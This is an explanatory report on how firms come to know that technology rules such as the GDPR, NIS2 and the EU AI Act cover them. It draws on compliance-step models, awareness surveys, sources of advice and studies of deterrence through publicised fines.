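# How regulated firms learn that a technology rule applies to them

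## What a firm must know before it can follow a technology rule

Technology rules are laws that place duties on organisations because of how they handle data, secure their computer networks, or build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union (EU) has adopted several since 2016, and some US states now have laws for the developers of the most capable AI models. Few of these laws list the firms they cover, so firms usually have to work out for themselves whether a law applies to them. Some never check, and others reach the wrong conclusion.

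People disagree about how firms learn that a technology rule applies to them. Some think firms learn from publicised fines, while others point to suppliers and advisers, or to trade associations and auditors. Still others think firms mostly learn when a regulator contacts them directly. Suppliers, advisers, associations, auditors and insurers are all intermediaries, meaning anyone between the regulator and the firm who passes a rule on. A firm can know about a rule in several senses and still break it, so before weighing these views it helps to define exactly what a firm has to learn.

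### Four steps from publication to action

A firm that follows a rule on purpose has heard that the rule exists (rule awareness), correctly judged that the rule applies to it (coverage awareness), and learned what the rule requires of it (duty knowledge). It has then acted on what it knows.

Suppose the owner of a dental practice with eight staff has read about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, in news stories about social networks, and thinks it is a law about social networks. The owner has only rule awareness. A year later, a colleague mentions that the law also covers patient files. The owner now has coverage awareness, but thinks the law requires only a password on the computer. Even after a consultant provides the full list of duties, the owner may not act on it.

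The idea of compliance as a series of steps is older than most technology rules. Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied caterers in England and Wales using a model that earlier researchers had built for large food manufacturers. In that model, a business identifies and interprets the regulations, works out whether it has to change anything, chooses a response, tells its staff and carries it out. The small caterers did not see identifying and interpreting rules as part of their job, and expected the inspector to do it for them. Around 42% did not understand what "hazard analysis" meant or what it required them to do, though the law obliged them to find the points at which their food could become unsafe. A publican whose inspector had demanded new floor tiles understood the demand but objected that nobody prepares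 food on the floor. A leaflet might have helped caterers understand hazard analysis, but it would not have answered the publican's objection.

Café owners rarely have to wonder whether food law applies to them, so the model barely includes that question. For technology rules, it needs a separate step in which the firm works out whether a rule applies to it.

Real firms do not always take the four steps in order, or take them all. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, wrote to German website owners about a privacy fault in the way their sites counted visitors. Twenty-two of the sites used the free tier of the hosting service WordPress.com, which had itself installed the counting tool. After one of the owners got in touch, WordPress.com corrected the fault centrally, and the other owners became compliant without having to know anything. *Do People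 Know the Law?* (2021), a review of research on legal knowledge, questions the direct path from rule to behaviour because people tend to assume that the law matches their own norms. A firm that thinks it treats customer data decently may feel no need to check. *Compliance Ethnography* (2022), which draws on close observation of Chinese organisations, cautions that what businesses do in response to a law is hard to capture as a yes or a no. The four steps are therefore useful for locating where firms drop out, but they describe poorly how any one firm behaves.

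### Why coverage is hard to judge

Older kinds of regulation often establish whether a firm is covered before it starts business. A bank needs a licence before it takes deposits, so it has already dealt with its regulator. Most technology rules have no such step. They apply when a firm takes up an activity, falls into a role or passes a threshold, and a firm can do any of these without first applying to a regulator.

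The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since May 2018, covers the processing of personal data wholly or partly by automated means. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. Coverage does not depend on a firm's size or on whether it holds a licence, so a hairdresser's online booking calendar is enough. The GDPR also covers firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A covered firm needs a legal ground for each use of the data, must inform the people concerned and must keep the data secure. A firm can easily work out whether it is covered, but one that does not think of itself as handling data has no reason to check.

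The EU's cybersecurity directive, the *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), covers a firm in a listed sector such as energy, transport or health if it is at least medium-sized, which generally means 50 or more staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Covered firms must manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. A firm often needs to know more than its own sector and size to tell whether it is covered. Staff at partner and linked companies can count towards the total, so a subsidiary with 30 people may be in scope because of its parent, although member states can make allowance for subsidiaries that run their own systems. Some firms are in scope at any size, including operators of the domain name system, which translates web names into network addresses. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state writes it into national law, so a group with companies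 in three member states has three versions to read. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) warns that many organisations do not realise that the German version may cover them, and its examples of covered sectors include food and mechanical engineering.

Most duties under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, depend on a firm's role. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and regulates the rest more lightly. For a given system a firm may be a provider or a deployer, and providers have the stricter duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A company that buys a screening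 tool off the shelf is a deployer. If it pays a contractor to build the tool and runs it in-house under the company's name, it is probably a provider, even if its staff wrote none of the code. The Law Society of Ireland, in *Many firms ‘unclear on AI obligations’* (2025), reported a survey in which a quarter of respondents were unclear whether their use of AI might make them providers.

Sometimes a firm cannot tell whether a rule applies because the text itself is unclear. An AI system can count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act because it is a "safety component" of a product. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, acknowledges that the original definition of that term was too unclear for providers to classify their own systems, and it replaces the definition. It also postpones the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and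 to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, and softens the duty to make staff literate in AI. Even a firm that had correctly identified its duties could therefore have outdated knowledge of them. A firm that had heard only that "the AI Act is delayed" would also have been wrong about much of it, because the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

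All three laws rely on self-identification, meaning that the firm, not the regulator, must work out whether it is covered. NIS2 is the clearest case because, under the 2016 directive it replaced, member states identified the operators of essential services. They did this so differently that the European Union replaced their discretion with the uniform sector-and-size test. This made coverage more even across countries, but it also moved much of the sorting from a few dozen public offices to every firm that might be in scope. Member states must still list covered organisations, but they compile the list from details the organisations must submit, and they may set up systems for firms to register themselves. The AI Act has a stronger check for one group. A provider that concludes that a system on the list of high-risk uses poses no significant risk must document that judgement and register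 the system. Inspectors can check these records, but they won't have them for firms that never assessed their systems.

### A funnel with invented numbers

Losses compound from step to step. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 firms. The rates here are invented to show the arithmetic. If 80% of the firms have heard of the rule, 60% of those correctly judge that it covers them, 70% of that group know their duties, and 75% of those who know their duties act, then 252 firms act.

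| Firms remaining | Starting case | Every firm hears | 90% judge coverage rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rule | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have heard of it | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Judge rightly that it covers them | 480 | 600 | 720 |
| Know their duties | 336 | 420 | 504 |
| Act | 252 | 315 | 378 |

Only a quarter of the firms comply, although none of the four rates looks very low. A publicity campaign that reached every firm would add 63 compliant firms, while raising the share that judge coverage correctly from 60% to 90% would add 126. Because the number of compliant firms depends on the product of the four rates, the effect of raising one rate depends on the ratio of its new value to its old one. Going from 80% to 100% multiplies the result by 1.25, and going from 60% to 90% multiplies it by 1.5. Raising the lowest rate can therefore increase compliance the most. Perfect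 rule awareness alone would give 315 compliant firms, perfect follow-through 336, perfect duty knowledge 360 and perfect coverage awareness 420.

The ranking would change with other rates, so the arithmetic cannot show which step is weakest in practice. The calculation also probably overstates the effect of the publicity campaign, because it assumes that the 200 firms that had missed the news were as attentive as the 800 that caught it. If only 30% of those 200 judged their coverage correctly, the campaign would add about 32 compliant firms instead of 63. The funnel also leaves out firms that wrongly believe the rule covers them and spend money as a result.

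### Regulators and deterrence

National data protection authorities (DPAs) enforce the GDPR in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) describes their work as issuing guidance where the law is unclear and taking enforcement action. It gives the example of cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask visitors for permission to track them. In December 2021 the French DPA, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta because their banners had no "reject" button beside the "accept" button. Google then changed its banner across the EU.

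Google's change is an example of specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection or penalty on the firm that received it. If a shoe shop in Lille read about the case and added a reject button to its site, that would be general deterrence, the effect of a penalty on other firms.

Much of the effect of deterrence may come from information rather than fear. A third of the businesses that Yapp and Fairman studied showed no awareness of food safety problems on their premises until an inspector raised them. When a business like that improves after a visit, the threat of a penalty may have had little to do with it. General deterrence demands more of a business than specific deterrence, because nobody has visited to explain the problem. The owner of a shoe shop has to come across news of a case about a search engine, see that it also concerns the shop, and understand what to change.

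### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys are the only practical way to find out what large numbers of firms have heard and believe, so they give the most direct evidence of rule awareness. They are weaker evidence of coverage awareness, because respondents may be wrong about whether a rule covers them. Just over 60% of the respondents in the Irish survey called their organisation a "deployer", but checking how many were right would require examining what their AI systems do. Surveys may also overstate rule awareness when few firms reply, because people who fill in a questionnaire about a regulation have probably heard of it. Yapp and Fairman mention a survey that approached 875 small and medium-sized firms and received 15 replies.

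A covered firm that adds itself to an official register, such as a national list under NIS2, has heard of the rule, correctly judged that it is covered, learned of at least one duty and acted on it. Researchers can count these firms without relying on anyone's memory or candour. However, they have to estimate separately how many firms should be on the register, and they cannot tell from it why a firm is missing. The firm may not know about the rule, may have misunderstood it, may have been too busy to register or may have chosen not to. The same uncertainty applies when registrations lag, as they did in Germany after the March 2026 deadline. Registration also does not show that a firm has good security.

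Automated measurement examines firms' conduct directly instead of relying on their own accounts. Dimova and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries, covering 2018 to 2024, and found that the share of cookie-banner sites with a "reject all" button rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. No survey could have reconstructed that history. The method has gaps, since the software captured only 53.2% of the banners that a manual check found, and the study uses one button as a proxy for compliance with the GDPR as a whole. More important, the scan detects only the last of the four steps. The researchers suggest that website owners probably became more aware of their obligations after 2018, which is plausible, but the scan cannot distinguish an owner who has studied the law from one whose web designer changed a setting.

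Field experiments provide the best evidence on causes. Maass and colleagues scanned about 1.3 million German websites for those that used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' network addresses before Google stores them. German supervisory authorities and a German court regarded this as a breach of data protection law. The researchers then randomly assigned 4,754 such sites to receive a letter, an email or, in the control group, nothing. After two months, 56.6% of the notified owners had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group. Because the assignment was random, the messages very probably caused the difference.

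They also varied the wording, which helps to separate owners' motives. About a month after the first message, roughly 30% of owners had fixed the fault if the message mentioned only visitors' privacy, 43% if it cited the GDPR and 50% if it also mentioned fines. Of the 477 owners who answered a later survey, 58.9% had heard of the setting beforehand, but only 12.7% had known that it was missing from their own site. This gap resembles the one between hearing of a rule and recognising that it applies to oneself. However, the respondents chose to take part and probably trusted the messages more than the owners who did not reply.

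The owners who were told they were breaking the GDPR learned from a single page that the rule existed, that it applied to them, what it required and where to find help, so the results don't show which of these they had been missing. The fix was also unusually quick. Among owners who used the researchers' checking tool and repaired their sites, the fastest quarter finished within 3.3 minutes of their first scan. Few duties under NIS2 or the AI Act can be met that quickly, so firms that know about those duties are probably less likely to act on them than the owners in this experiment were.

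## How many firms know, and where they say they heard

Pollsters have often measured whether firms have heard of a rule. They have less often measured whether firms know the rule applies to them, and have mostly done so through indirect questions. Most of their figures are about the GDPR in the UK, and a few newer ones are about the EU AI Act.

### Hearing of the rule

For its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018*, the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) asked 1,519 businesses whether they had heard of the "General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR" before the interview. The interviews took place between October and December 2017, about half a year before the GDPR took effect, and 38% of the businesses said yes. The share was 31% among businesses with 2 to 9 staff, 49% among those with 10 to 49, 66% among those with 50 to 249 and 80% among larger ones. It was 79%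 in finance and insurance and 25% in construction.

An earlier poll had produced the same headline figure. The law firm Irwin Mitchell paid the polling company YouGov to question 2,129 senior decision-makers online in April 2017. Irwin Mitchell's *Getting Ready For The New Data Protection Challenge* reports that 38% of them had heard of the GDPR, and 71% did not know that it allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Together, the two awareness figures suggest that months of publicity did not raise awareness.

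However, awareness among medium and large companies probably rose by 20 points or more during 2017. In YouGov's April poll, 22% of small, 43% of medium and 56% of large companies had heard of the GDPR, well below what DCMS found later that year. Some of the gap may come from comparing an online poll with DCMS's interviews. YouGov's overall average must have given much more weight to managers in larger companies, because almost all businesses are small and an average that counted each business once would have been close to 22%.

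Once the GDPR applied, hardly anyone said they had not heard of it. In November 2019 the Data & Marketing Association (DMA), a UK trade body, asked managers in firms with up to 250 staff how aware they were of the changes the GDPR had brought. Only 2% reported no awareness, and 68% rated theirs as good or moderate (*SMBs and GDPR*, 2020).

UK organisations that use personal data must register with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and pay it a yearly fee unless they are exempt. ICO (2021) surveyed 208 non-exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff that had not paid, a group more likely to be unaware of the rules. Only 12% had never heard of data protection or the GDPR, and another 28% knew just the name. The question mentioned both terms, so people who knew only the older one, data protection, could still say yes. Only 22% knew that small businesses had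 to register and pay.

Awareness of the AI Act has so far resembled awareness of the GDPR at a similar stage. After the Act came into force in August 2024, the German digital industry association Bitkom commissioned a survey of 602 companies. According to Silicon's *Only One in Four Companies Engaged with the AI Act*, 24% were unaware of the Act, 21% were just beginning to engage with it and 3% had studied it in depth. In June 2025 the Dutch Chamber of Commerce, KVK, surveyed 651 entrepreneurs online. Half did not know the Act, and 7% considered themselves well informed. That was fourteen months before the Act's general application date in August 2026. Thirteen months before the GDPR applied, 62% of YouGov's respondents had not heard of it. The Dutch result is worse than the earlier German one, probably because KVK included self-employed people. If the GDPR is a guide, more firms have heard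 of the Act since these surveys.

### Judging whether it applies

DCMS asked businesses that had heard of the GDPR whether they had changed how they operated in response, and 27% said they had. That is about 10% of all businesses surveyed. DCMS did not ask whether businesses thought the GDPR applied to them, so those that had heard of it but made no changes may have thought it irrelevant, not known what to change, or put the work off.

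YouGov came closer to measuring whether firms knew the GDPR applied to them. It asked what effect the GDPR would have on the respondent's business, and 41% expected none. The most common reasons were that it was not an issue for their sector (33%) and that they did not serve consumers (22%), while 10% said that the UK was leaving the EU. These are poor reasons, since a firm that sells only to other firms still keeps records on its own staff, and the government had said that the GDPR would apply after Brexit. However, a firm that already followed the older data protection law carefully could rightly expect little change while knowing that the GDPR applied to it. YouGov also appears to have asked everyone the question, including the 62% who had just said they had not heard of the GDPR, so many answers were probably guesses.

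The DMA tested firms more directly by listing types of data, asking which of them the GDPR applied to, and comparing the answers with the kind of customers each firm served. It found that 38% of firms did not think the GDPR necessarily applied to their own customers' data, although 68% had claimed good or moderate awareness. Only 5% said the law did not apply to their firm at all, so most of the 38% must have accepted that the GDPR covered them but been wrong about how much of their data it covered. Some may have ticked the boxes carelessly, or ticked only the types of data they held. The sample was also small, at 293 respondents according to Research Live's *DMA survey highlights gaps in SME GDPR knowledge and compliance*.

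The 5% were almost all senior people in the smallest firms, and some of them gave their firm's size as the reason. The ICO found the same belief among unregistered firms. Given a list of reasons for not registering, 26% said businesses of their size did not need to, 24% said they did not process any personal information, and 19% said they had been advised that they did not need to. In follow-up interviews, owners explained that they kept only clients' contact details, or that most of their information was in their phone and email, all of which is personal data. One owner of a one-person business had often seen the term GDPR but thought it was for "proper companies". Among firms with 10 to 49 staff, 58% considered data protection highly relevant to their business, compared with 18% of smaller firms.

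A firm can also misjudge whether a rule applies to it because it is mistaken about what it does. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), which covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026, only 12% of those that had a website and handled personal data said they collected it through cookies. Some sites do not need to, but the government suspects that some owners do not know what their site collects, especially if they paid somebody else to build it. Many of the German owners whom Maass and colleagues contacted were also mistaken about their sites.

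Firms seem more willing to admit uncertainty about the AI Act. Four in ten entrepreneurs surveyed by KVK did not know whether it would affect them. Among businesses with at least ten staff, 44% expected some effect, compared with 22% of smaller ones. Three in ten entrepreneurs used tools such as ChatGPT, and KVK says using them usually brings only minor duties, so a sole trader who expects no effect may be nearly right.

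For the Irish survey about providers and deployers, the law firm Arthur Cox questioned senior executives and people in legal, compliance, risk, data and IT jobs, the Law Society of Ireland reported. That makes the result more worrying, because if a quarter of such people cannot tell whether their company is a provider, the share among ordinary managers is probably higher.

### Sponsors, samples and question wording

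Many of these surveys had sponsors that profit when firms feel unprepared. Irwin Mitchell told readers that general advice would not be enough and they needed a specialist. Xynics, the data protection consultancy that sponsored the DMA survey, wrote in its foreword that it had "set out to prove" that its experience of struggling firms was common. In 2019 the insurer Hiscox found that 39% of small-business owners did not know whom the GDPR affects, according to Compare the Cloud's *9 in 10 SME owners still lacking information on GDPR compliance*.

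In the same year, the website GDPR.eu surveyed 716 small-business leaders in Spain, the UK, France and Ireland. Proton, an encrypted email provider, runs the site, and one survey question was about encrypted email.

The sponsor's influence shows more in the headlines than in the counts. Around half of the GDPR.eu respondents were not completely sure that they met two of the law's requirements, explaining their use of data in plain language and having a legal ground for it. The site published this under the title *Millions of small businesses aren't GDPR compliant, our survey finds* (2019), but a firm that is unsure may still comply. The Law Society of Ireland likewise opened its article by saying that 25% of companies were unclear about their obligations, although the question was about whether they might count as providers. The counts look more reliable, since YouGov's results for a law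 firm, compared by firm size, fit with what a government department found half a year later. Public bodies can also have a stake in the answers. The ICO collects the fee, and it used its 2021 survey partly to test which messages might persuade firms to pay.

Sponsors have reason to make firms look ignorant, but respondents tend to overstate what they know. About two-thirds of those in the GDPR.eu survey said they used end-to-end encrypted email, which only the sender and recipient can read. Only about 9% of them could name the service, and other answers included Mailchimp, a tool for sending newsletters. Among the DMA's respondents, 80% were confident that they complied with the GDPR, but only 10% said their preparations had made them fully compliant.

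The ICO has seen the same problem in its yearly survey of organisations that hold personal data. In the ICO's *Data controller study year 2 findings*, organisations often reported using technologies such as AI or anonymisation, but follow-up interviews showed that they did not use them, or not for personal data. The share that felt very or fairly familiar with data protection law rose from 64% in the first wave, which the ICO's *Data Controller Study* (2024) describes, to 78% in the second, while awareness of the ICO itself rose only from 59% to 63%. The 14-point rise in familiarity came within a year, more than five years after the GDPR took effect, so it probably has more to do with how people rated themselves than with what they learned.

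Naming a law in the question also makes awareness look higher, because recognising a name is easier than knowing what it refers to. In the UK government's data survey, 79% of businesses that handled digital data had heard of the ICO, but that includes the 17% who chose "heard of it but did not know what it was". DCMS asked about the GDPR with a yes-or-no question, which would count such respondents as aware, so its 38% probably includes some people who knew only the name.

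Surveys that leave out the smallest firms also overstate awareness. DCMS excluded sole traders, who made up 74% of the ICO's first representative sample of organisations that hold personal data. If sole traders had been as aware in 2017 as the next smallest businesses, at 31%, including them in that proportion would have lowered DCMS's overall figure from 38% to about 33%. They were probably less aware, which would have lowered it further. Surveys that aim to include tiny firms can still miss them, because the official business register leaves out firms that are not registered for sales or payroll tax. For its 2026 survey, the UK government used a commercial database that contains such firms. For its *Data Controller Study 2026* (2026), the ICO also sought out and interviewed 20 sole traders and very small organisations that had not heard of it.

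### Where firms turn for help

The best evidence on channels comes from the UK government's *Business Perceptions Survey 2024*. Between October 2024 and January 2025, interviewers telephoned the person responsible for legal and compliance matters at 2,000 businesses and asked which sources the business used to help it comply with regulation of any kind. Respondents could name several.

| Source of help | 1–4 staff | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250+ |
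|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers such as accountants, lawyers and consultants | 66% | 72% | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Official government or regulator websites | 57% | 63% | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Trade associations and business organisations | 47% | 55% | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| Friends, family and other personal contacts | 48% | 48% | 49% | 41% | 32% |
| Other websites | 45% | 46% | 48% | 59% | 59% |
| Inspectors or regulatory officers | 28% | 40% | 47% | 56% | 60% |

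Advisers are the most common source and official websites the second most common among businesses of every size. Inspectors rise from last place among the smallest businesses to third among the largest, while friends and family fall from third to last. The share of businesses naming trade associations stays near one half at every size. The figures for the largest businesses come from only 123 interviews, so small differences between them mean little.

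Contact with inspectors depends on industry as well as size. In hotels and catering, 58% of businesses used inspectors for help, as Yapp and Fairman's small caterers did. The figure was 27% in the group that includes information and communication companies. So the businesses most likely to face technology rules are among the least used to learning from inspectors.

A firm with an adviser does not necessarily hear about every rule from that adviser. In the 2024 survey, 70% of all businesses used advisers for regulation in general, but only 37% of the DMA's respondents had received specialist advice on the GDPR before it took effect. In the smallest firms, about three-quarters had received none. Those who had taken advice most often named a GDPR consultant (47%), a lawyer (40%) or an industry body (36%). Of the firms with a good grasp of what the GDPR covers, 43% had taken advice early, compared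 with 28% of the more confused firms. The advice may have improved their understanding, but firms that already cared about the subject were also more likely to pay for advice.

Firms do not always use the sources they trust. The ICO's unregistered firms most often looked for data protection information through general internet searches, but they placed more trust in government bodies, specialist consultants, accountants, trade associations and the ICO itself. Many could not have gone to the ICO, because 41% of them, and 51% of those with fewer than ten staff, had never heard of it. By contrast, the Federation of Small Businesses found in early 2018 that 52% of the small firms starting to prepare for the GDPR would go to the ICO for advice, but those firms already knew they had something to prepare for. Accountants reach more of the firms that do not know. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's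 Office calls for accountants to play their role* (2023) cites research in which 34% of small and medium-sized firms trusted their accountants for advice, and 20% relied on them to keep up to date with data protection.

All these questions are about where firms go for help, not where they first hear of a rule. A business looking for help already knows it has something to comply with, so the rankings are better evidence of duty knowledge than of rule awareness. Hearing of a rule in the first place seems to be harder. Of the eight possible burdens of regulation listed in the 2024 survey, the one businesses most often agreed with (65%) was keeping up to date with which regulations they had to comply with.

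The ranking in the 2024 survey also has no entry for customers, suppliers or the news, though customers clearly matter in some cases. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned interviews with 22 businesses that sent or received data across borders. DSIT's *UKBDS 2024 international data transfer qualitative research findings* (2025) reports that these businesses often used the legal tools for such transfers because a contract obliged them to. The closest evidence on news of penalties is that 70% of the businesses that used advisers did so partly because they worried about penalties, but the survey did not ask where that worry came from.

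## The view that publicised fines teach firms

Many firms worry about penalties although no regulator has ever threatened them with one. On one view, they worry because they read about penalties on other firms, and this news also teaches them the rules. The law firm CMS, which keeps a public database of GDPR fines, comes close to this view when it writes in the *Executive Summary* (2026) of its latest yearly report that enforcement has significantly increased awareness of data protection across sectors and countries. CMS counts fines and does not survey firms, so support for the view has to come from deterrence theory and from studies of how firms respond when a regulator penalises another firm.

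### The expected penalty

Economists usually explain deterrence with a model that Gary Becker and George Stigler developed around 1970. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, describes it in a review of research on polluters for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A business in this model compares what it gains by breaking a rule, mainly the money it saves, with the penalty it can expect. It follows the rule if

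*p* × *F* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and penalises the breach, *F* is the size of the penalty and *C* is the cost of complying.

Suppose that following the GDPR would cost an online furniture shop €6,000 a year, and the owner thinks that ignoring it carries a 2% chance each year of a €100,000 fine. The expected penalty is €2,000 a year, so ignoring the law is cheaper. To change that, the authority would have to more than triple either the chance of a fine or its size. Raising fines would take fewer inspectors than catching three times as many shops. But according to the law firm DLA Piper's yearly *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025), John Edwards, the UK Information Commissioner, argued in November 2024 that large fines would tie up his office in litigation for years, and that neither their size nor their number was a good measure of impact.

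Publicity can overcome this problem because the owner acts on a guess about the chance of a fine. Suppose the owner reads in a trade magazine that the authority has fined three furniture shops in a year, and now puts the chance at 8%. The expected penalty rises to €8,000, so following the law becomes cheaper, even if the true chance is still 2%. Publicity can also increase the penalty. If the owner expects bad press to cost another €250,000 in sales, the total loss would be €350,000. Even at a 2% chance, the expected loss is €7,000, which makes following the law cheaper.

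Shimshack attributes general deterrence to the regulator's reputation, meaning what firms believe the regulator will do. He says research on pollution strongly supports the finding that general deterrence is substantial. The research also suggests that the effect fades and reaches only some firms, but he does not regard either point as proven.

### How news of a fine could teach coverage

The formula assumes the owner knows that the GDPR covers the shop. An owner who is unsure will discount the penalty further, so the condition becomes *q* × *p* × *F* > *C*, where *q* is how likely the owner thinks it is that the rule applies. If *q* is 10%, the expected penalty falls from €8,000 to €800, and fines would have to exceed €750,000 before this owner acted. If the magazine story convinces the owner that the law covers furniture shops, and *q* rises to 90%, the expected penalty is €7,200 and a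 €100,000 fine is enough to make the owner act.

An owner who has never wondered whether the GDPR applies to their business does not weigh the risk of a fine. News of a fine first has to make them ask whether it applies. A story about a similar business could probably do this better than official guidance, because people read about competitors and neighbours out of interest. In a few lines, the story might name the business, describe what it did and state the fine, so the reader could learn that the rule exists, who it covers and one thing it requires.

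Some GDPR fines could teach firms that the law applies to them. CMS finds that unlawful video surveillance is by far the most common reason for fines in hotels, restaurants and bars, and that most cases concern individual businesses or small operators. A restaurant owner who thinks of the GDPR as a law about websites could learn from such a case that it also covers the restaurant's security cameras.

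The largest GDPR fine to date, which made international news, is the €1.2 billion that the Irish authority imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. A restaurant owner who reads about it learns that the GDPR exists and that it applies to Meta. The news may even reinforce the belief, which the ICO found among unregistered firms, that the law is not meant for small businesses.

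### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest evidence that news of a penalty changes what other firms do comes from workplace safety in the United States. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. Before 2009, OSHA's regional offices decided which cases to publicise. In May 2009, headquarters told them to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff, $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Johnson describes a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, where an inspector issued $73,275 in penalties. The town's newspaper ran the story on the day of the release.

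Johnson used the cutoff for a natural experiment of the kind economists call a regression discontinuity design. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the $41,000 case. OSHA kept the cutoffs internal, so employers could not bargain or plan around them. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. If they found fewer violations near the publicised workplaces than near the unpublicised ones, the publicity was very probably the reason.

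In the working paper, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at those neighbouring workplaces, a fall of 73%. Inspections following serious accidents also fell, which suggests that the workplaces became safer and not just better at passing inspections. An earlier study estimated that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Employers therefore seem to have responded more strongly to news about a neighbour than they usually do to an inspection of their own workplace.

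The published article equates one press release with 210 additional inspections. The working paper had put the figure at 40 or more, which Johnson called conservative. The figure depends heavily on how the comparison is made, but even at 40, a press release would cost far less than inspections with the same effect. OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016 and reached less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules.

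Penalties also seem to matter in pollution control. Johnson cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Michael Ward, in which EPA inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

It is harder to say whether the press releases taught employers anything. They could have made managers think that an inspection was more likely, or that OSHA was cracking down on a particular hazard. They could also have given workers an argument for safer conditions, or a reason to quit. Johnson compared areas with strong and weak labour unions. After a press release about a neighbour, workplaces improved where unions were strong, including those without a union of their own, but not where unions were weak. Johnson concludes that employers acted to avoid costly reactions from workers.

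That result counts against the idea that publicity works mainly by informing managers, since managers in weakly unionised areas could read the same newspapers. However, workers in strongly unionised areas may have told managers news they would otherwise have missed. Johnson's data cannot show whether managers learned something or came under pressure.

The effect may be weaker for data protection. Workers who read about an unguarded machine are at risk themselves and can complain to their employer. Customers of a furniture shop rarely know how it stores their addresses and have less reason to ask. The releases also depended on local newspapers. The American Economic Association, which published the study, warns that the decline of unions and local news might weaken the effect even for workplace safety.

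### What privacy professionals report

noyb's *DPO survey* (2024) asked people who work on GDPR compliance what moves their companies. noyb is a privacy group that the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, and it brings complaints against companies across Europe. In November 2023 it questioned 1,048 data protection professionals, including data protection officers (DPOs), the specialists whom the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint.

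Of these, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance. High fines on other organisations were considered influential by 61.5%, and fines of any size on other organisations by 51.6%. Some 52% said that another company's loss of reputation had an effect. By contrast, 46% considered the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit, not influential.

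Of the respondents, 48.5% said that decisions by their own country's DPA were influential, but only 23.0% said this of decisions by foreign DPAs. The GDPR is one law for the whole EU, so a Spanish decision should in principle interest a Portuguese firm. In practice, firms seem to give foreign decisions about half as much attention as domestic ones.

noyb has a stake in these answers. Its own complaints led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that EU authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which cites the survey under a heading that equates more fines with more compliance. The survey measured what professionals believe about their companies, and nobody checked whether those companies changed anything after a fine.

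The respondents may also like fines because fines strengthen their position within the firm. In the same survey, 46% said sales and marketing staff pressed them to limit compliance, and 32% felt such pressure from senior management. A DPO who has lost an argument about a customer database can reopen it with a news story about a competitor's fine. The DPO learns little from the story, and the marketing director may already have known the rule too, but both now have a reason to act on it.

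### Fines in Spain, Ireland and Germany

If firms attend mostly to their own authority, what they can learn from fines depends on where they are. CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) lists 2,685 published fines with complete details up to 1 March 2026, worth about €6.11 billion. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which also includes the UK, gives a total of €7.1 billion by January 2026. Much of the gap probably comes from Amazon's €746 million fine, which DLA Piper counts but a Luxembourg court set aside in March 2026.

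Both law firms can count only the fines that authorities disclose. The EDPB publishes totals reported by the national authorities, whether or not they publicised the individual cases. Its figures for 2025 are in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* and PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* both summarise. Comparing the EDPB's totals with the CMS database gives a rough idea of how many fines the public can find out about.

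| | Spain | Ireland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines in 2025 (EDPB) | 324 | 4 | 499 |
| Their total value (EDPB) | €45.2 million | €530.8 million | €48.1 million |
| Average fine in 2025 | €139,500 | €132.7 million | €96,400 |
| Total value, May 2018 to January 2026 (DLA Piper) | €135 million | €4.04 billion | at least €137 million |
| Published fines, 2018 to March 2026 (CMS) | 1,048 | 106 at most | 106 at most |

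The upper limits of 106 come from CMS's ranking, in which Italy, Romania and Poland follow Spain with between 106 and 490 published fines each. Every other country must therefore have 106 or fewer.

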